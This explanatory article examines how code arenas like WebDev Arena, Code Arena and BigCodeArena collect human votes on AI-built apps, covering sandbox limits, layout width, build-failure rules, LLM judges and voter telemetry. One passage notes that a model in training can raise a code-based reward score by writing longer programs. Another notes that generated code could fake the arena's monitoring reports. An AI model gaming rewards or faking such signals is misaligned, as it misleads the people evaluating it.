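Not every browser blocks alert, confirm and prompt dialogs in frames from other origins. Chrome for Developers (2021) announced that Chrome would block them because they could imitate messages from the surrounding site. CodePen, a site where people publish small web projects, runs those projects in iframes from a separate domain, and CSS-Tricks reports that its staff woke up to a mass of support tickets about broken projects after the change. Google temporarily reversed the change, according to TechRadar's *Google reverses embarrassing website-breaking Chrome update*.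 *Disallow alert/confirm/prompt in cross-origin-domain subframes* (Denicola, 2021) proposed the same change for WebKit, the engine in Safari, and WebKit's developers marked the proposal "resolved later". Two voters with different browsers may therefore see the same game behave differently.

CodePen found out what had happened because users complained about projects they knew had worked the day before. An arena voter has never seen the game before, so they will probably blame the model for the failure.

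Applying the same restrictions to both outputs can still be unfair, because models have different coding habits. A model that often saves progress or offers a download will be at a greater disadvantage than one that builds simpler apps. An arena could list the blocked features in its system prompt, although it would then be testing how well models write for the arena. It could also tell the voter when it has blocked something. Willison has built a small experiment along these lines, in which a sandboxed app reports a blocked network request to the surrounding page, which then asks the user whether to allow it. A simpler notice ("this app tried to save data, which the preview doesn't allow") would at least help voters tell a faulty app from a restricted one.

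### Half a screen each

Two equal panels side by side on a screen 1,440 pixels wide can each be at most 720 pixels wide. A 240-pixel sidebar lowers that maximum to 600, and margins and a gap between the panels reduce it further.

Showing two websites side by side can change their layout as well as their text size, because modern websites adapt to the available width, which for a page in an iframe is the width of the frame. In Tailwind, a designer writes the narrow layout first, then adds changes that apply at or above certain widths. Many layouts switch at 768 pixels. Below that, a row of three columns may become a single column, and a menu may shrink to an icon. A 1,440-pixel screen leaves each website at most 720 pixels, so the voter sees the narrow version of both and may not realize that a wide version exists.

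Panel width mattered a lot in WebDev Arena because its system prompt made every model use Tailwind. For example, a visitor might ask for an office dashboard, and one model might design an excellent wide layout but neglect the narrow one, while the other does the opposite. The second model wins in half-width panels, even though most people would open a dashboard on a full screen.

A larger monitor helps only up to a point. Each panel reaches 768 pixels only if the screen is at least 1,536 pixels wide and nothing else takes up width. Tailwind's next default breakpoint, 1,024 pixels, requires a screen at least 2,048 pixels wide, so voters on a common 1,920-pixel monitor see the middle layout. Voters with different screens therefore compare different layouts, and the label doesn't show which ones unless the arena records panel width.

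An arena can instead show one app at a time across the full window, with a button to switch between them. The voter then has to compare one app with a memory of the other, as when comparing two pieces of music. The arena can also draw each page at full width and shrink the picture by half. This keeps the wide layout, but ordinary 16-pixel text looks like 8-pixel text. For most requests, full-width views with quick switching seem better, since the voter can read and use what the model designed. For phone apps, two narrow panels work better.

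Height causes similar problems. The preview tool on Hugging Face gives each app a frame 600 pixels high. A game fixed at 800 by 800 pixels would lose its bottom quarter, and in a panel 720 pixels wide it would also lose a strip on the right. If the frog starts at the bottom of the screen, the player has to scroll to find it.

### Keys, scrolling and addresses

A browser sends keystrokes to only one frame at a time. Until the voter clicks inside a game, pressing the arrow keys scrolls the arena's page or does nothing, so a game that opens with "Press space to start" may seem broken. A game with a "Start" button happens to avoid the problem, because clicking the button also makes the browser send keystrokes to that game's frame. When the voter moves on to the second game, they have to click inside it too.

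Scrolling can go wrong even after that click. Unless a game turns off the browser's default arrow-key scrolling, each jump may also move the page inside the frame. When a user scrolls to the end of the framed page with a mouse wheel, the arena's page around it can start to scroll. The mouse-wheel problem comes partly from the arena, since a full browser tab has no outer page to scroll.

If both games start as soon as they load, one runs unattended while the voter plays the other. If game B is about getting a frog across a road, for example, the frog may be run over while the voter is playing game A, and the voter then finds a "Game over" screen. An arena could load each game only when the voter opens it, or put a restart button above both panels.

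Full-screen view solves some of these problems, but under the HTML standard, a framed game can fill the screen only if the arena adds the `allowfullscreen` attribute. The arena can also enlarge the frame itself or let the voter open the app in a new tab. A new tab has no iframe around it, so storage and dialogs that failed in the panel may work there. That gives the voter a better idea of the app, but voters who open the tab judge it under different conditions from those who don't. Visitors to Code Arena can open and share preview links, according to its help page (Arena, 2026).

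A battle also stops being anonymous if an app's address contains the model's name, or if one company's models always use a recognisable host. Fullstack Code Arena shows a slash in place of the preview address, and clicking it opens a list of the app's pages. Whatever the reason for this design, a neutral label is safer than a revealing address. The address behind the label needs to be neutral too, because the voter may open the link in a new tab.

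The app itself may reveal which model built it, for example in a page footer or a code comment. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filter for leaked identities more consistently across its votes. This filtering is harder for apps than for chat. Arena advertises the Fullstack version for building chatbots that connect to OpenAI, so a filter that removed every battle containing the word "OpenAI" would discard these legitimate requests. It would also miss a company's name inside a picture.

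### What the answer form did to the ratings

WebDev Arena's form made the models' replies easy for its software to handle but hurt their performance. The team tested several models, including o1, o3-mini and Gemini models, with and without the form, and rated each version separately. Every model did better without the form. The largest gain was 88.76 points, for a Gemini model. Arena's post is inconsistent about the smallest gain, giving a range that starts at 12.98 points but also saying that o3-mini-high improved least, by 16.08.

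With a lead of 88.76 points, the Gemini model without the form would win about 62 of every 100 decisive battles against the same model with it. For the smallest gain, either figure gives about 52 wins in every 100. Arena reports that all the differences were statistically significant, though by Lee's formula, reliably detecting a difference as small as 12.98 points would take about 7,500 direct battles.

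The form lowered the Gemini model's score by about 73 points more than o3-mini-high's, which is enough of a difference to change the order of a leaderboard. In the early ranking shown in Willison's post, two models shared third place with about 973 points and two shared fifth with about 910. An extra 73 points would have lifted either fifth-placed model above both models in third.

The test doesn't show why the form did harm. One possible reason is the order of the fields. A language model writes from beginning to end, and the form put the list of packages before the code. If the frog game turned out to need an animation package that the model hadn't listed, it was too late to add it, and the game would fail to build. The form also treated the code as one long piece of text, in which the model had to mark every line break and quotation mark in a special way. A single mistake could spoil an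 otherwise good program.

Some models couldn't fill in the form directly, so they wrote their code in their usual format and a small OpenAI model ("GPT-4-mini" in the post) converted it. These models' ratings therefore depended partly on the conversion.

Code Arena replaced the form with tools, but tools affect results too. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own. In July 2026 the changelog listed GPT-5.6 Sol with its "xhigh" setting twice for Code Arena, first with the label "codex-harness" and later without it. Separate entries are sensible because they show developers which combination of model and harness earned the rating, but they also split the votes, so each entry takes longer to reach a precise rating.

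### Should a failed build count as a loss?

Sometimes the voter has no working program to judge. In WebDev Arena, 18% of votes were "both bad". Arena says the cause was often a package that failed to install, code that couldn't be compiled into a form the computer can run, or an app that mishandled its own data. Some models, most often Llama 3.1, tried to use packages that didn't exist.

Even so, voters chose a winner more often than in Chatbot Arena. Ties, including "both bad" votes, made up 26% of votes in WebDev Arena and 35% in Chatbot Arena. If the 18% "both bad" figure covers the same votes as the 26%, only about 8% were ties between acceptable apps. Arena concludes that web apps are easier to tell apart than chat answers. That is probably true, but part of the reason may be that in some battles one app ran and the other didn't. Such a battle is easy to decide but doesn't measure design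 quality.

For a rough estimate of how common these battles are, suppose every build has a 20% chance of failing, independently of its rival. Both builds then fail in 4% of battles, and exactly one fails in 32%. For both to fail in 18% of battles, the failure rate would have to be about 42%, and nearly half of all battles would have exactly one working app, which seems too many. Probably some "both bad" votes were for apps that ran but disappointed the voter, and some requests were so hard that both models tended to fail. In any case, an arena's rule for a single failure will usually affect more battles than its rule for two.

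The choice of rule can even determine which model ranks first. In this example, model A's builds fail 10% of the time and model B's fail 30%, again independently. When both games run, voters prefer B's in 60% of battles. If both builds fail, the arena records a tie under the rules in the first two rows below and discards the battle under the rule in the third.

| Rule when one build fails | A's share of the points | Result |
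|---|---|---|
| The failed build loses | 53.7% | A leads by 26 rating points |
| The battle is a tie | 43.7% | B leads by 44 |
| The battle doesn't count | 40% | B leads by 70 |

The first rule suits a developer who wants a game that works on the first try, while the third suits one who can fix a broken build and cares mainly about the design. The second seems to have little use because it rewards a model for producing nothing.

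The same objection applies when both builds fail and the arena counts "both bad" votes as ordinary ties, as *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did. A weak model that fails alongside a strong one then gains rating points, because it was expected to lose. Arenas could avoid this by leaving "both bad" votes out of the head-to-head ratings and publishing them as a separate failure rate.

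How an arena treats an individual failure should depend on the cause. If a model writes code that can't run, it should lose, since a user would have received a broken program. If the sandbox runs out of memory because the arena set the limit too low, or the service that supplies packages is down, the arena should discard the battle or, better, retry the build before showing it to anyone. These two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart, but the arena can test the sandbox by running a simple app in it that is known to work. If that app also fails, the arena's setup is at fault. To check for problems with the iframe, the arena can open the output in a separate tab and see whether the error disappears.

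Automatic rules for assigning blame also make mistakes. Arena used simple rules to detect models' command-line errors on its separate leaderboard for agents. The rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. In October 2026 the company replaced them with an LLM judge that considers each command's purpose and the cause of any error. Such a judge can be wrong too, so an arena that uses one for builds should publish each model's build failure rate beside its rating. A developer could then see that voters prefer model B's frog games, but that three in ten of those games never start.

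## Does using an output, and not just looking at it, make votes better?

Arenas let people try generated programs before voting because code that reads well can fail when it runs, and an attractive first screen can have buttons that do nothing.

Zhuo and colleagues give an example in which it was hard to pick the better output by reading the code. A user wanted a gallery website that adapts to different screens, and two models both wrote code that looked reasonable. Once the code ran, model B's page, an attractive, working grid of pictures, was clearly better than model A's.

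For some programs, even watching them run isn't enough to judge them. Suppose frog game A opens on a painted river with drifting logs, while game B has flat blue and green stripes. A voter comparing screenshots would pick A. But when the voter presses the up arrow, B's frog hops across and scores a point, while A's frog lands on the first log, the log slides out from under it, and the frog drowns. This happens every time because model A left out the code that carries the frog along with the log. Nobody can cross the river in game A, so the voter picks B.

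Faults like this are common even in sites that load without trouble. *WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 647 checks. In each check, an AI agent carries out an operation on a generated page and another model decides whether the page responded as expected. Every site that Claude Opus 5 built from the plain instructions started properly, but the sites fully passed only 245 checks, partly passed another 245 and failed 157. Some of the failures may be the agent's own mistakes, but few of the real faults would show on a first screen.

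*Cookie-Bench* (2026) found that still images are especially misleading for simulations, such as physics demonstrations. Without video, an automatic judge agreed with people in 73.4% of comparisons on how the simulations looked, but in only 46.7% on how well they worked. The screenshots often looked complete even when the physics didn't respond to the user.

### What BigCodeArena found

BigCodeArena, which Zhuo and colleagues described in October 2025, lets voters run the generated code, use the result, and edit the code. It supports ten programming languages and eight execution environments, including React for web pages, PyGame for games and an interpreter for ordinary programs. In five months it collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. After the team discarded conversations that had fewer than two rounds or in which no code ran, 4,731 votes on ten models remained.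 Besides ordinary visitors, the voters included fifteen volunteer programmers whom the team had asked to hold longer conversations.

The researchers then tested whether execution results help an LLM judge predict these votes. Fifteen models judged each battle twice, first from the code alone and then from the code plus its results, which could include text output, error messages and screenshots. Each judge had to answer A, B or tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Thirteen of the fifteen did better with the results. The table gives five examples.

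| LLM judge | Accuracy from code alone | Accuracy with execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The two judges that got worse were both InternVL3 models. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that some models can't yet combine code and images reliably.

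None of these judges used the programs, however. They received only screenshots of each program's starting state. This may explain why, among the thirteen judges that improved, the average gain was 13.7 percentage points for diagrams but only 3.4 for websites. A screenshot shows nearly all of a diagram, but only the first screen of a website. The comparison is rough, because diagrams made up just 3% of the requests.

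Seeing the output could even push judges away from the voter's choice. In one battle, two programs simulated drifting particles that stick together and grow into branching clusters, and the voter preferred B. Ten of the fifteen judges agreed with the voter from the code alone, but only five did once they saw the output. Unlike the judges, the voter could move sliders that control the growth, which may explain the difference, though one battle isn't enough to establish that.

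BigCodeArena also logged clicks, key presses and scrolling. One user who had asked for an event planner picked a date and time, added a video link, typed a placeholder name, and checked that the form worked. The user then complained that the page looked boring, asked for emojis and brighter colours, and created a more detailed event in the new version. Arena designers would want users to do roughly this, testing the functions before judging the appearance.

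People who are given a working program may not test it thoroughly. Of the 5,557 sessions the team analysed, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. The average PyGame session took 32 seconds and included about 21 key presses and five clicks. That is long enough to find a bug at the start of a game, but probably not one in the third level.

### Can a record of use predict the vote?

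In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent use websites and apps from Code Arena. The researchers, several of whom work at Arena, took 6,858 pairs of these programs, with the votes that real users cast in July 2026. They removed ties, failed builds and near-identical pairs, and kept only votes from people who had spent one to ten minutes on the sites.

The agent opens a site and takes up to 30 actions, such as clicks or key presses, looking at the screen before choosing each one. In games, the software pauses play while the agent decides what to do, so that the delay doesn't make it lose. A judge then receives the user's request, the code and the record of both visits, and predicts which site the user preferred. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours one position.

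With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy was 65.6% from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with a record of use. The data contained no ties, so guessing would have scored 50%. With the record of use, the judge got about 100 more of the 6,858 pairs right than with the screenshot. This is a small gain, and the judge still got nearly a third of the votes wrong.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the other judge, showed no significant difference between the three conditions. Chi and colleagues suspect that it is so well tuned for code that it makes poor use of pictures. If so, the result reflects that model's weakness with pictures rather than what a record of use contains.

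The researchers also trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes. Its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.2% when it had records of use as well as code. Elsewhere, they report 69.7% for a reward model with the full code and 70.8% for their trained model with interaction. If those figures are comparable, adding records of use to the full code raised accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 2. A version given only records of use reached 69.0%.

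#### Which programs benefit, and how much use is needed?

Chi and colleagues compared a record of use with a screenshot in 28 tests, covering seven categories of website for each of the two LLM judges and two versions of the reward model. The record of use was significantly better in 14, significantly worse in one and not clearly different in 13.

Simulations gained the most, an average of 2.8 percentage points, followed by games with 1.7. The gain for simulations was significant in all four cases, including Luna, which had shown no overall gain. This makes sense because a company's home page displays most of its content, while a simulation has to respond to the user.

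A further experiment on 3,327 pairs of games tested how much of the recording matters for predicting votes. Reward models that received only the first image of each game, and no code, predicted 64.4% of votes. With the first four images they reached 67.8%, and with all 26 they reached 69.3%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from adding the second, third and fourth images. Sharper screenshots made almost no difference, so these early images must have supplied something that a still picture lacks, such as movement or a response to a key press.

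The first few moves may reveal most of what is good or bad about a game. Or voters may have judged mainly by those moves, in which case later images would add little even if the game stopped working properly on level three. BigCodeArena's short sessions make this second explanation plausible. The experiment can't separate the two because its only measure of success is the vote.

#### Finding faults

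Another of the paper's experiments used a standard other than votes. Its data came from conversations in which people built games with an AI agent and complained when something broke, such as the player falling through a platform. The researchers turned these conversations into 412 requirements, 323 broken and 89 working, and a human annotator checked them.

GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements by inspecting the code and 71.1% when it could also play the game. For working requirements, playing made little difference (91.0% and 92.1%). This is more direct evidence that use exposes faults, but it may overstate the advantage because the faults came from players' complaints, so they were faults that players could notice.

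Using the output also helped with repairs. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tried to fix the broken requirements and checked its own work after each attempt. Within five attempts, it fixed 75.5% of them when it could play the game and 55.4% when it could only inspect the code. Sol, a stronger model, decided whether the repairs had worked.

#### The effect on training

Chi and colleagues then used their reward models to train a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, to build websites. One copy learned from a reward model that scored only code, and the other from one that scored only records of use. To save time and money, they made these records with a random-clicking program instead of an AI agent. They left out games, which are hard to play well by clicking at random.

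The copy that learned from use wrote 35.7% less code than the other copy, and 11.5% of its builds failed, compared with 18.7%. Reward models that are given code tend to score long programs higher, so a model in training can raise its score by writing more. If the reward model is given only the site, extra code that doesn't change how the site looks or behaves doesn't raise the score. The difference in failed builds is harder to explain, because both copies received the same penalties for them, but shorter programs may have fewer opportunities for errors.

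Learning from use also raised the model's win rate against the original, untrained version by 6.7 percentage points, counting only sites that worked. Its sites were about as good overall as those produced with the code-based reward. An automatic judge decided these wins, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the new sites. The researchers trained each copy with a single random seed, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

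### Do people vote better when they can interact?

These experiments show that using a program reveals information about how people vote on it, but not that the same people would vote differently, or better, if they could use it instead of just looking at it.

Every vote in both data sets came from someone who could use the programs. If the voters had seen only screenshots, a judge with screenshots might have predicted their choices just as well. A judge can also become better at predicting votes without becoming better at judging quality. For example, if voters like a pointless animation, a judge that watches it will predict their votes more accurately.

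The same limit applies to *PerceptUI* (2026), which used WebDevJudge, a collection of human preferences between generated websites, to test judges that saw only screenshots. All of the judges had low agreement with the human preferences. The researchers infer from the judges' errors that some preferences depend on how a site works and whether it does what the user asked, which a static image can't fully show. That is plausible, but they did not observe the voters.

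A direct test would randomly assign people either to view still images of pairs of AI outputs or to use working versions of the same pairs, then compare the two groups' votes. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The closest human evidence comes from research on ordinary websites. Thielsch et al. (2015), in *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, asked 57 students to rate how easy ten websites would be to use after seeing screenshots for a twentieth of a second, half a second or ten seconds. The students later carried out tasks on the live sites and rated the sites again. Their first ratings were not significantly related to their later ratings or to how quickly and successfully they completed the tasks, but were closely related to how attractive they found the sites.

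This suggests that a vote based on a screenshot may reveal very little about how well a site works, even when voters think they are judging that. But the students rated one site at a time, they rated ease of use rather than overall preference, and people, not AI, had designed the sites. The study also covered only ten sites, so it could have missed a modest relationship. A person choosing between two frog games might care less about usability, or might notice an obvious design flaw more easily with a second game beside it.

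Thielsch et al. also describe a model by Lee and Koubek in which people's preferences depend more on looks than on usability before they use something, and about equally on both afterwards. If that holds for AI outputs, voters who try an output would give more weight to usability than voters who only look at it, but would still consider appearance.

Using a site can change how attractive people find it. In *Is beautiful really usable?*, 80 participants each used one of four versions of an online shop, which were either more or less attractive and either more or less usable. Usability affected how attractive people found the shop after using it, but attractiveness did not affect how usable they found it. The researchers note that this may depend on the study's conditions, including the strong difference in usability between versions. Thielsch et al. cite other work in which looks did affect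 usability ratings even after use.

Suppose one model wins 60% of battles when people see screenshots and 50% when they use the programs. With the same error rates that Lee used for comparing models, the missing experiment would need about 515 decisive votes in each group to detect that change. This would show whether interaction changes votes, but showing that it improves them would also require a separate measure of quality, such as whether each program passes a list of tests or which one people still prefer after a week of use.

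### What interactive voting costs

Trying two programs takes time. In Chi and colleagues' data, which excluded the quickest and slowest voters, the median voter took 188 seconds to vote after the models finished.

Suppose a glance at two screenshots takes 20 seconds and a proper trial takes three minutes. Trials then produce a ninth as many votes in the same amount of volunteer time, which makes confidence intervals three times as wide.

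If the prettier of two frog games wins 60% of votes from people who only glance at them but 45% from people who play them, collecting more votes from glances doesn't help. But when both games work equally well, glances will probably give the same result as trials with less effort. The choice between glances and trials depends on how often good looks hide faults, which will differ between a logo and an online shop.

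Hands-on evaluations can end up with few votes. *Computer Agent Arena*, which compares AI agents that operate a computer, reports 2,201 high-quality votes on 12 agents. That is about 33 votes for each pair of agents if spread evenly, but detecting a 60% win rate from direct battles takes 263. Sun and colleagues required their human raters to open and use both websites before choosing. Four raters judged 350 pairs of websites across seven models, but only one rater judged each pair, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

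A busy site such as Code Arena can collect far more votes, but it is unclear how many of its voters try the apps properly. Requiring a longer trial might also drive away impatient visitors, and those who stayed might have different tastes from those who left.

Interaction also exposes voters to the arena's own faults, such as blocked storage, which wouldn't show in a screenshot.

Finally, two voters who use the same program may not see the same things. One plays the frog game for ten seconds and enjoys it, while another reaches the second level and finds that it never loads. If the game places its cars at random, one player may get an easy road and the next an impossible one. Zhuo and colleagues had two experienced programmers vote again on 470 BigCodeArena battles and attribute most of the disagreements to this problem. Often both programs ran but handled input or errors differently, so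 each person's preference could depend on what they tried.

Over many votes, this variety is useful. If a fifth of players reach the broken level, roughly a fifth of the votes can reflect it, and a similar share of real users would run into it. But few requests in an arena receive more than one vote, so the label a reward model learns from may depend on whether one person played for another ten seconds.

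## How can an arena tell whether a voter inspected both outputs?

An arena can't observe attention directly, but it can automatically record behavior (telemetry), such as how long the page stayed open or, if the outputs are games, whether the voter clicked inside the second one. Paid studies can also test people with questions that have known answers. All of these measures can mislead.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | How it can mislead |
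|---|---|---|---|
| Total time before the vote | There was time for a proper look | How the voter divided that time | A voter who left to make tea looks careful |
| Dwell time on each side | How long each output was open or under the pointer | What the voter did with it | Two panels on one screen are both open the whole time |
| Scrolling and clicks | The voter operated the output | Whether the voter noticed the result | A confusing site attracts more clicks than a clear one |
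| Playback time | How long each track or clip played | Whether anyone was listening | Three replays of the opening look like one long listen |
| Mouse or eye tracking | Which parts the voter looked at | What the voter made of them | The method itself can change how people read |
| Test questions | The voter could answer that question | Attention in other battles | The question tells the voter where to look |

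### Time on the page

Total time is the easiest measure to collect. Chi and colleagues measured the time from the models' last message to the vote, so their median of 188 seconds covers both sites. A voter who spent three minutes on frog game A and never touched game B would have the same record as one who spent 90 seconds on each.

The total can also include time away from the screen. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude this time in *PERSONAJUDGE* by subtracting idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. Their 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements on pairs of chat answers while the software logged 17 kinds of event, including mouse movements, scrolling and text selection. After the idle pauses were subtracted, the median judgement took 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 seconds for harmlessness.

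A rule that deletes idle pauses can delete reading time even with chat answers, since someone reading a long paragraph may not touch the mouse for 30 seconds. The rule could fail badly with games, because the arena's page normally receives no events while a voter plays inside an iframe. Two minutes of play would look like an idle pause, and the rule would delete it.

He and colleagues also tested whether telemetry helps a language model imitate a particular annotator. They gave the model examples of the annotator's earlier judgements and asked it to predict new ones, choosing A, B or neutral. With the judgements alone, average accuracy was 48.9% for harmlessness and 50.1% for helpfulness. Adding the event logs lowered it to 45.7% and 49.2%. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations instead of the logs raised it to 50.5% and 53.7%, but each explanation took about five minutes to collect,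 while the logs took no extra time.

A long list of mouse movements seems hard for a model to interpret. He and colleagues suggest that summaries, such as dwell time or the number of re-readings, might work better. But their experiment tested what telemetry reveals about a person's taste. Even a log that is little help in inferring taste could show that someone never opened one of the outputs.

### Seeing inside an iframe

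For websites and games, a record of what the voter did on each side would help show whether they inspected both. The safest way to display a generated game is on a separate origin, but this makes monitoring hardest because the same-origin policy hides the voter's actions inside the game from the arena's page.

The most informative remedy is to add JavaScript to each generated page before serving it. The script detects the voter's actions and reports them in messages to the surrounding page. Browsers allow such messages between origins as long as both pages include code for it.

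In BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues logged the time of each user action and its position relative to the size of the displayed page, so a researcher can replay a session even if the user resized the window. The average session on a plain web page lasted about 60 seconds and included 19 key presses and six clicks. Sessions on React apps averaged 32 seconds, 12 key presses and six clicks.

These counts need context because nineteen key presses could be one email address typed into a form or a few seconds of steering a frog in a game. Heavy use is also not a sign of approval, since a voter may click a button five times because it doesn't work.

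A reporting script has several costs:

- **It alters the artefact.** The voter no longer judges exactly what the model wrote. If the script slows the page or clashes with its code, the voter will blame the model.
- **It can lose track of the voter.** The app may open a new page that lacks the script, or its own security settings may block the script. A thorough test then looks like a glance.
- **It may not know what a click means.** Many games draw everything on one canvas, so the log gives the position of a click but not the object the player hit.
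- **The app can fake the reports.** The generated code runs in the same page as the script and can send the same messages.
- **It can record private information.** BigCodeArena's format includes the individual characters that people type. A voter testing a sign-up form might enter a real address, or a password they use elsewhere.

An arena can reduce the privacy risk by recording that the voter pressed a key but not which one. It then can't replay the session exactly, but it rarely needs an exact replay to tell whether the voter tried both apps.

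Other signals require no change to the artefact. The arena's page can detect when the keyboard focus, which decides where keystrokes go, moves to game B's frame. This shows that the voter clicked into game B at least once, unless the game took the focus by itself when it loaded, which may be possible in some browsers. The focus change doesn't show how long they played, because the focus stays in game B's frame if they then just look at game A. A voter who only scrolls with the mouse wheel may never move the focus.

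The arena can also time how long the pointer stays over each frame. That gives a rough dwell time on a computer with a mouse, but not on a phone.

An arena can also use the browser's page-visibility signal to detect when a voter switches to another tab or minimises the window, and subtract the time when the voting page was hidden. But opening a game in a new tab to test it properly also hides the voting page, so subtracting that time would penalise some of the most careful voters. The arena can partly avoid this by recording when a voter uses its "open in new tab" button and treating the hidden time that follows as time the voter may have spent testing the output.

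The simplest solution may be to show one app at a time, with a button to switch between them. Because the button is part of the arena's page, the arena can time each view without reading the contents of either frame, though this shows only that each app was on the screen. For a full-stack app, the server's log can add some detail, such as whether anyone saved a high score, but a game that runs entirely in the browser may send the server nothing after it loads.

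### Playback time

Music is easier to monitor because the arena's own player starts and stops the sound. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that compares AI-generated music and records when visitors play or pause each track. They can vote only after playing at least four seconds of each. This prevents votes on unplayed tracks, but four seconds is rarely enough to reach a chorus.

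People who judge music often stop listening well before the end. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CMI-Pref, a collection of 4,027 comparisons by 31 annotators. The median playback time was 13.5 seconds per track, and the mean was 22.8 seconds. These figures exclude eight of the 8,054 records that exceeded 500 seconds, probably because someone had left the page open.

The median track in the collection lasted 30 seconds and the mean was 69 seconds, so annotators usually decided before hearing a whole track. They listened only slightly longer to longer tracks. The correlation between track length and playback time was 0.28, so length accounts for about 8% of the variation in playback time.

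Playback times alone can't establish Ma and colleagues' conclusion that annotators typically listened long enough to make meaningful judgements. Thirteen seconds may be enough to notice distorted vocals, but the annotators also had to judge whether the music was well structured, and a song that loses its structure after the first verse could win because of its opening. Researchers could test the conclusion by asking the same people to hear both tracks in full and vote again.

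Total playback time also doesn't show which part of a clip the person heard. An annotator with 13.5 seconds of playback may have played the opening once or repeated the first few seconds three times. Music Arena's separate play and pause times help distinguish these cases, but neither system can detect muted speakers.

Listening records are personal data, especially when an arena links them across visits. Music Arena asks visitors for consent. Instead of storing their internet addresses, it combines each address with a secret string and converts the result into a code that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same code, so researchers can study a person's votes over time or spot spam. The site plans to publish this linked history, without the addresses. De Langis and colleagues warn that behavioural data such as mouse movements could reveal who a participant is.

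### What people read before they choose

De Langis and colleagues released PreferRead, a dataset that records how people read before choosing between two chat answers, in November 2025. They recruited 300 participants online and showed them 1,000 pairs, with three people judging each pair. All the text was blurry until the participant moved the mouse over it. The software counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 0.16 seconds.

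Participants often skipped the ends of answers, especially the answers they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suspect that readers recognise a weaker answer early and stop reading. The software counted an average of 55% of the words as read, but the true share is probably higher, since people pass over words like "a" and "the" too quickly for it to count them.

In 54% of trials, participants went back to the request or to an answer they had already left. In 38% of trials they returned to the answer they chose, and in 25% to the one they rejected. When they re-read anything, they usually looked at their chosen answer last. This looks like a final check before voting, so some re-reading may have happened after participants had mostly decided.

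The researchers then compared people who agreed about a pair with people who disagreed:

| Behaviour | Link with agreement |
|---|---|
| Re-reading any section | More common when people agreed |
| Going back and forth between the two answers | More common when people disagreed |
| Reading speed | 315 milliseconds per word when people agreed, 338 when they disagreed |
| Share of words read | No clear difference (58% and 57%) |

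Slow reading is therefore a poor sign of a reliable vote, probably because people take longer over outputs that are hard to choose between and still disagree. Re-reading may be a better sign, but the study doesn't show that making people re-read would improve their votes. People may re-read to confirm a choice when the pair is easy.

Going by the last row of the table, an arena that discarded votes from people who read less than half the text would lose many votes without any obvious gain in agreement. But agreement is an imperfect test of whether judges read carefully, because all three may skip a false statement in the final paragraph and agree on the wrong answer.

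Blurring the text also changes how people read. They can't glance ahead, and revealing each sentence takes effort, which may encourage them to stop early. In a pilot survey of 68 people, seven complained that the method slowed them down. Others liked it, and some felt the small window helped them focus. De Langis and colleagues say their findings apply to this way of reading.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded gaze and mouse movements and also found that people paid more attention to the early part of an answer, which suggests that the blur isn't the whole explanation. People reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but with longer answers they spent more of their time near the beginning.

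The same study tested how closely the mouse pointer follows the eyes. The pointer followed them poorly on short answers but well on medium and long ones, because people had to move the pointer over a long answer to scroll it. An arena that uses the pointer to infer where voters look will therefore get poor data on answers that fit on the screen. The same problem seems likely for a website that fits in its panel, until the voter starts clicking.

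Dwell time is not a reliable sign of which output a voter prefers, because an awkward sentence can hold a reader's attention as well as a good one. The evidence also conflicts. PreferRead's participants returned more often to the answer they chose, but in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study, people spent longer on the answer they rejected. That difference was small. If the differences followed a bell curve, the rejected answer would have had the longer reading time in about 58 of every 100 comparisons.

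*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* found that people read the left answer faster than the right one. Unequal time therefore isn't a sign of carelessness, and a rule that required equal time on both sides would reject some votes cast after ordinary reading.

### Questions with known answers

An arena can ask voters a question about the outputs to check what they noticed, instead of relying on mouse activity. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of adverts inside chatbot answers, gave its 12 annotators two attention checks with verifiable answers. For one, they had to identify which version placed the advert earlier. The researchers replaced records that failed either check with new ones from a second round of annotation.

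This question is useful because it concerns the two answers the voter is comparing. For the frog games, the equivalent would be "In which game does the frog start with three lives?" But the arena needs the correct answer for every pair, and these games are new to it. An AI agent could play them and write the question, but it will make mistakes. The question can also change the vote by drawing attention to lives when the voter would have cared more about the controls.

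Other projects insert separate test items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset whose annotators first completed ten training tasks. Attention tests made up 9.4% of these tasks, or about one per person. Annotators also had to explain every choice in writing during training, and 28% of annotations afterwards. A specific reason, such as "the frog drowns on the first log", is stronger evidence than a click that the voter inspected the outputs, but it takes time to write and someone has to check it.

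*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using test comparisons whose preferred answer is highly certain. But if the winner is obvious from the first screen, a voter who only glances will pass. The earlier pair of frog games would be a better test, because the game with the painted river is impossible to win and anyone who prefers it has probably not played it.

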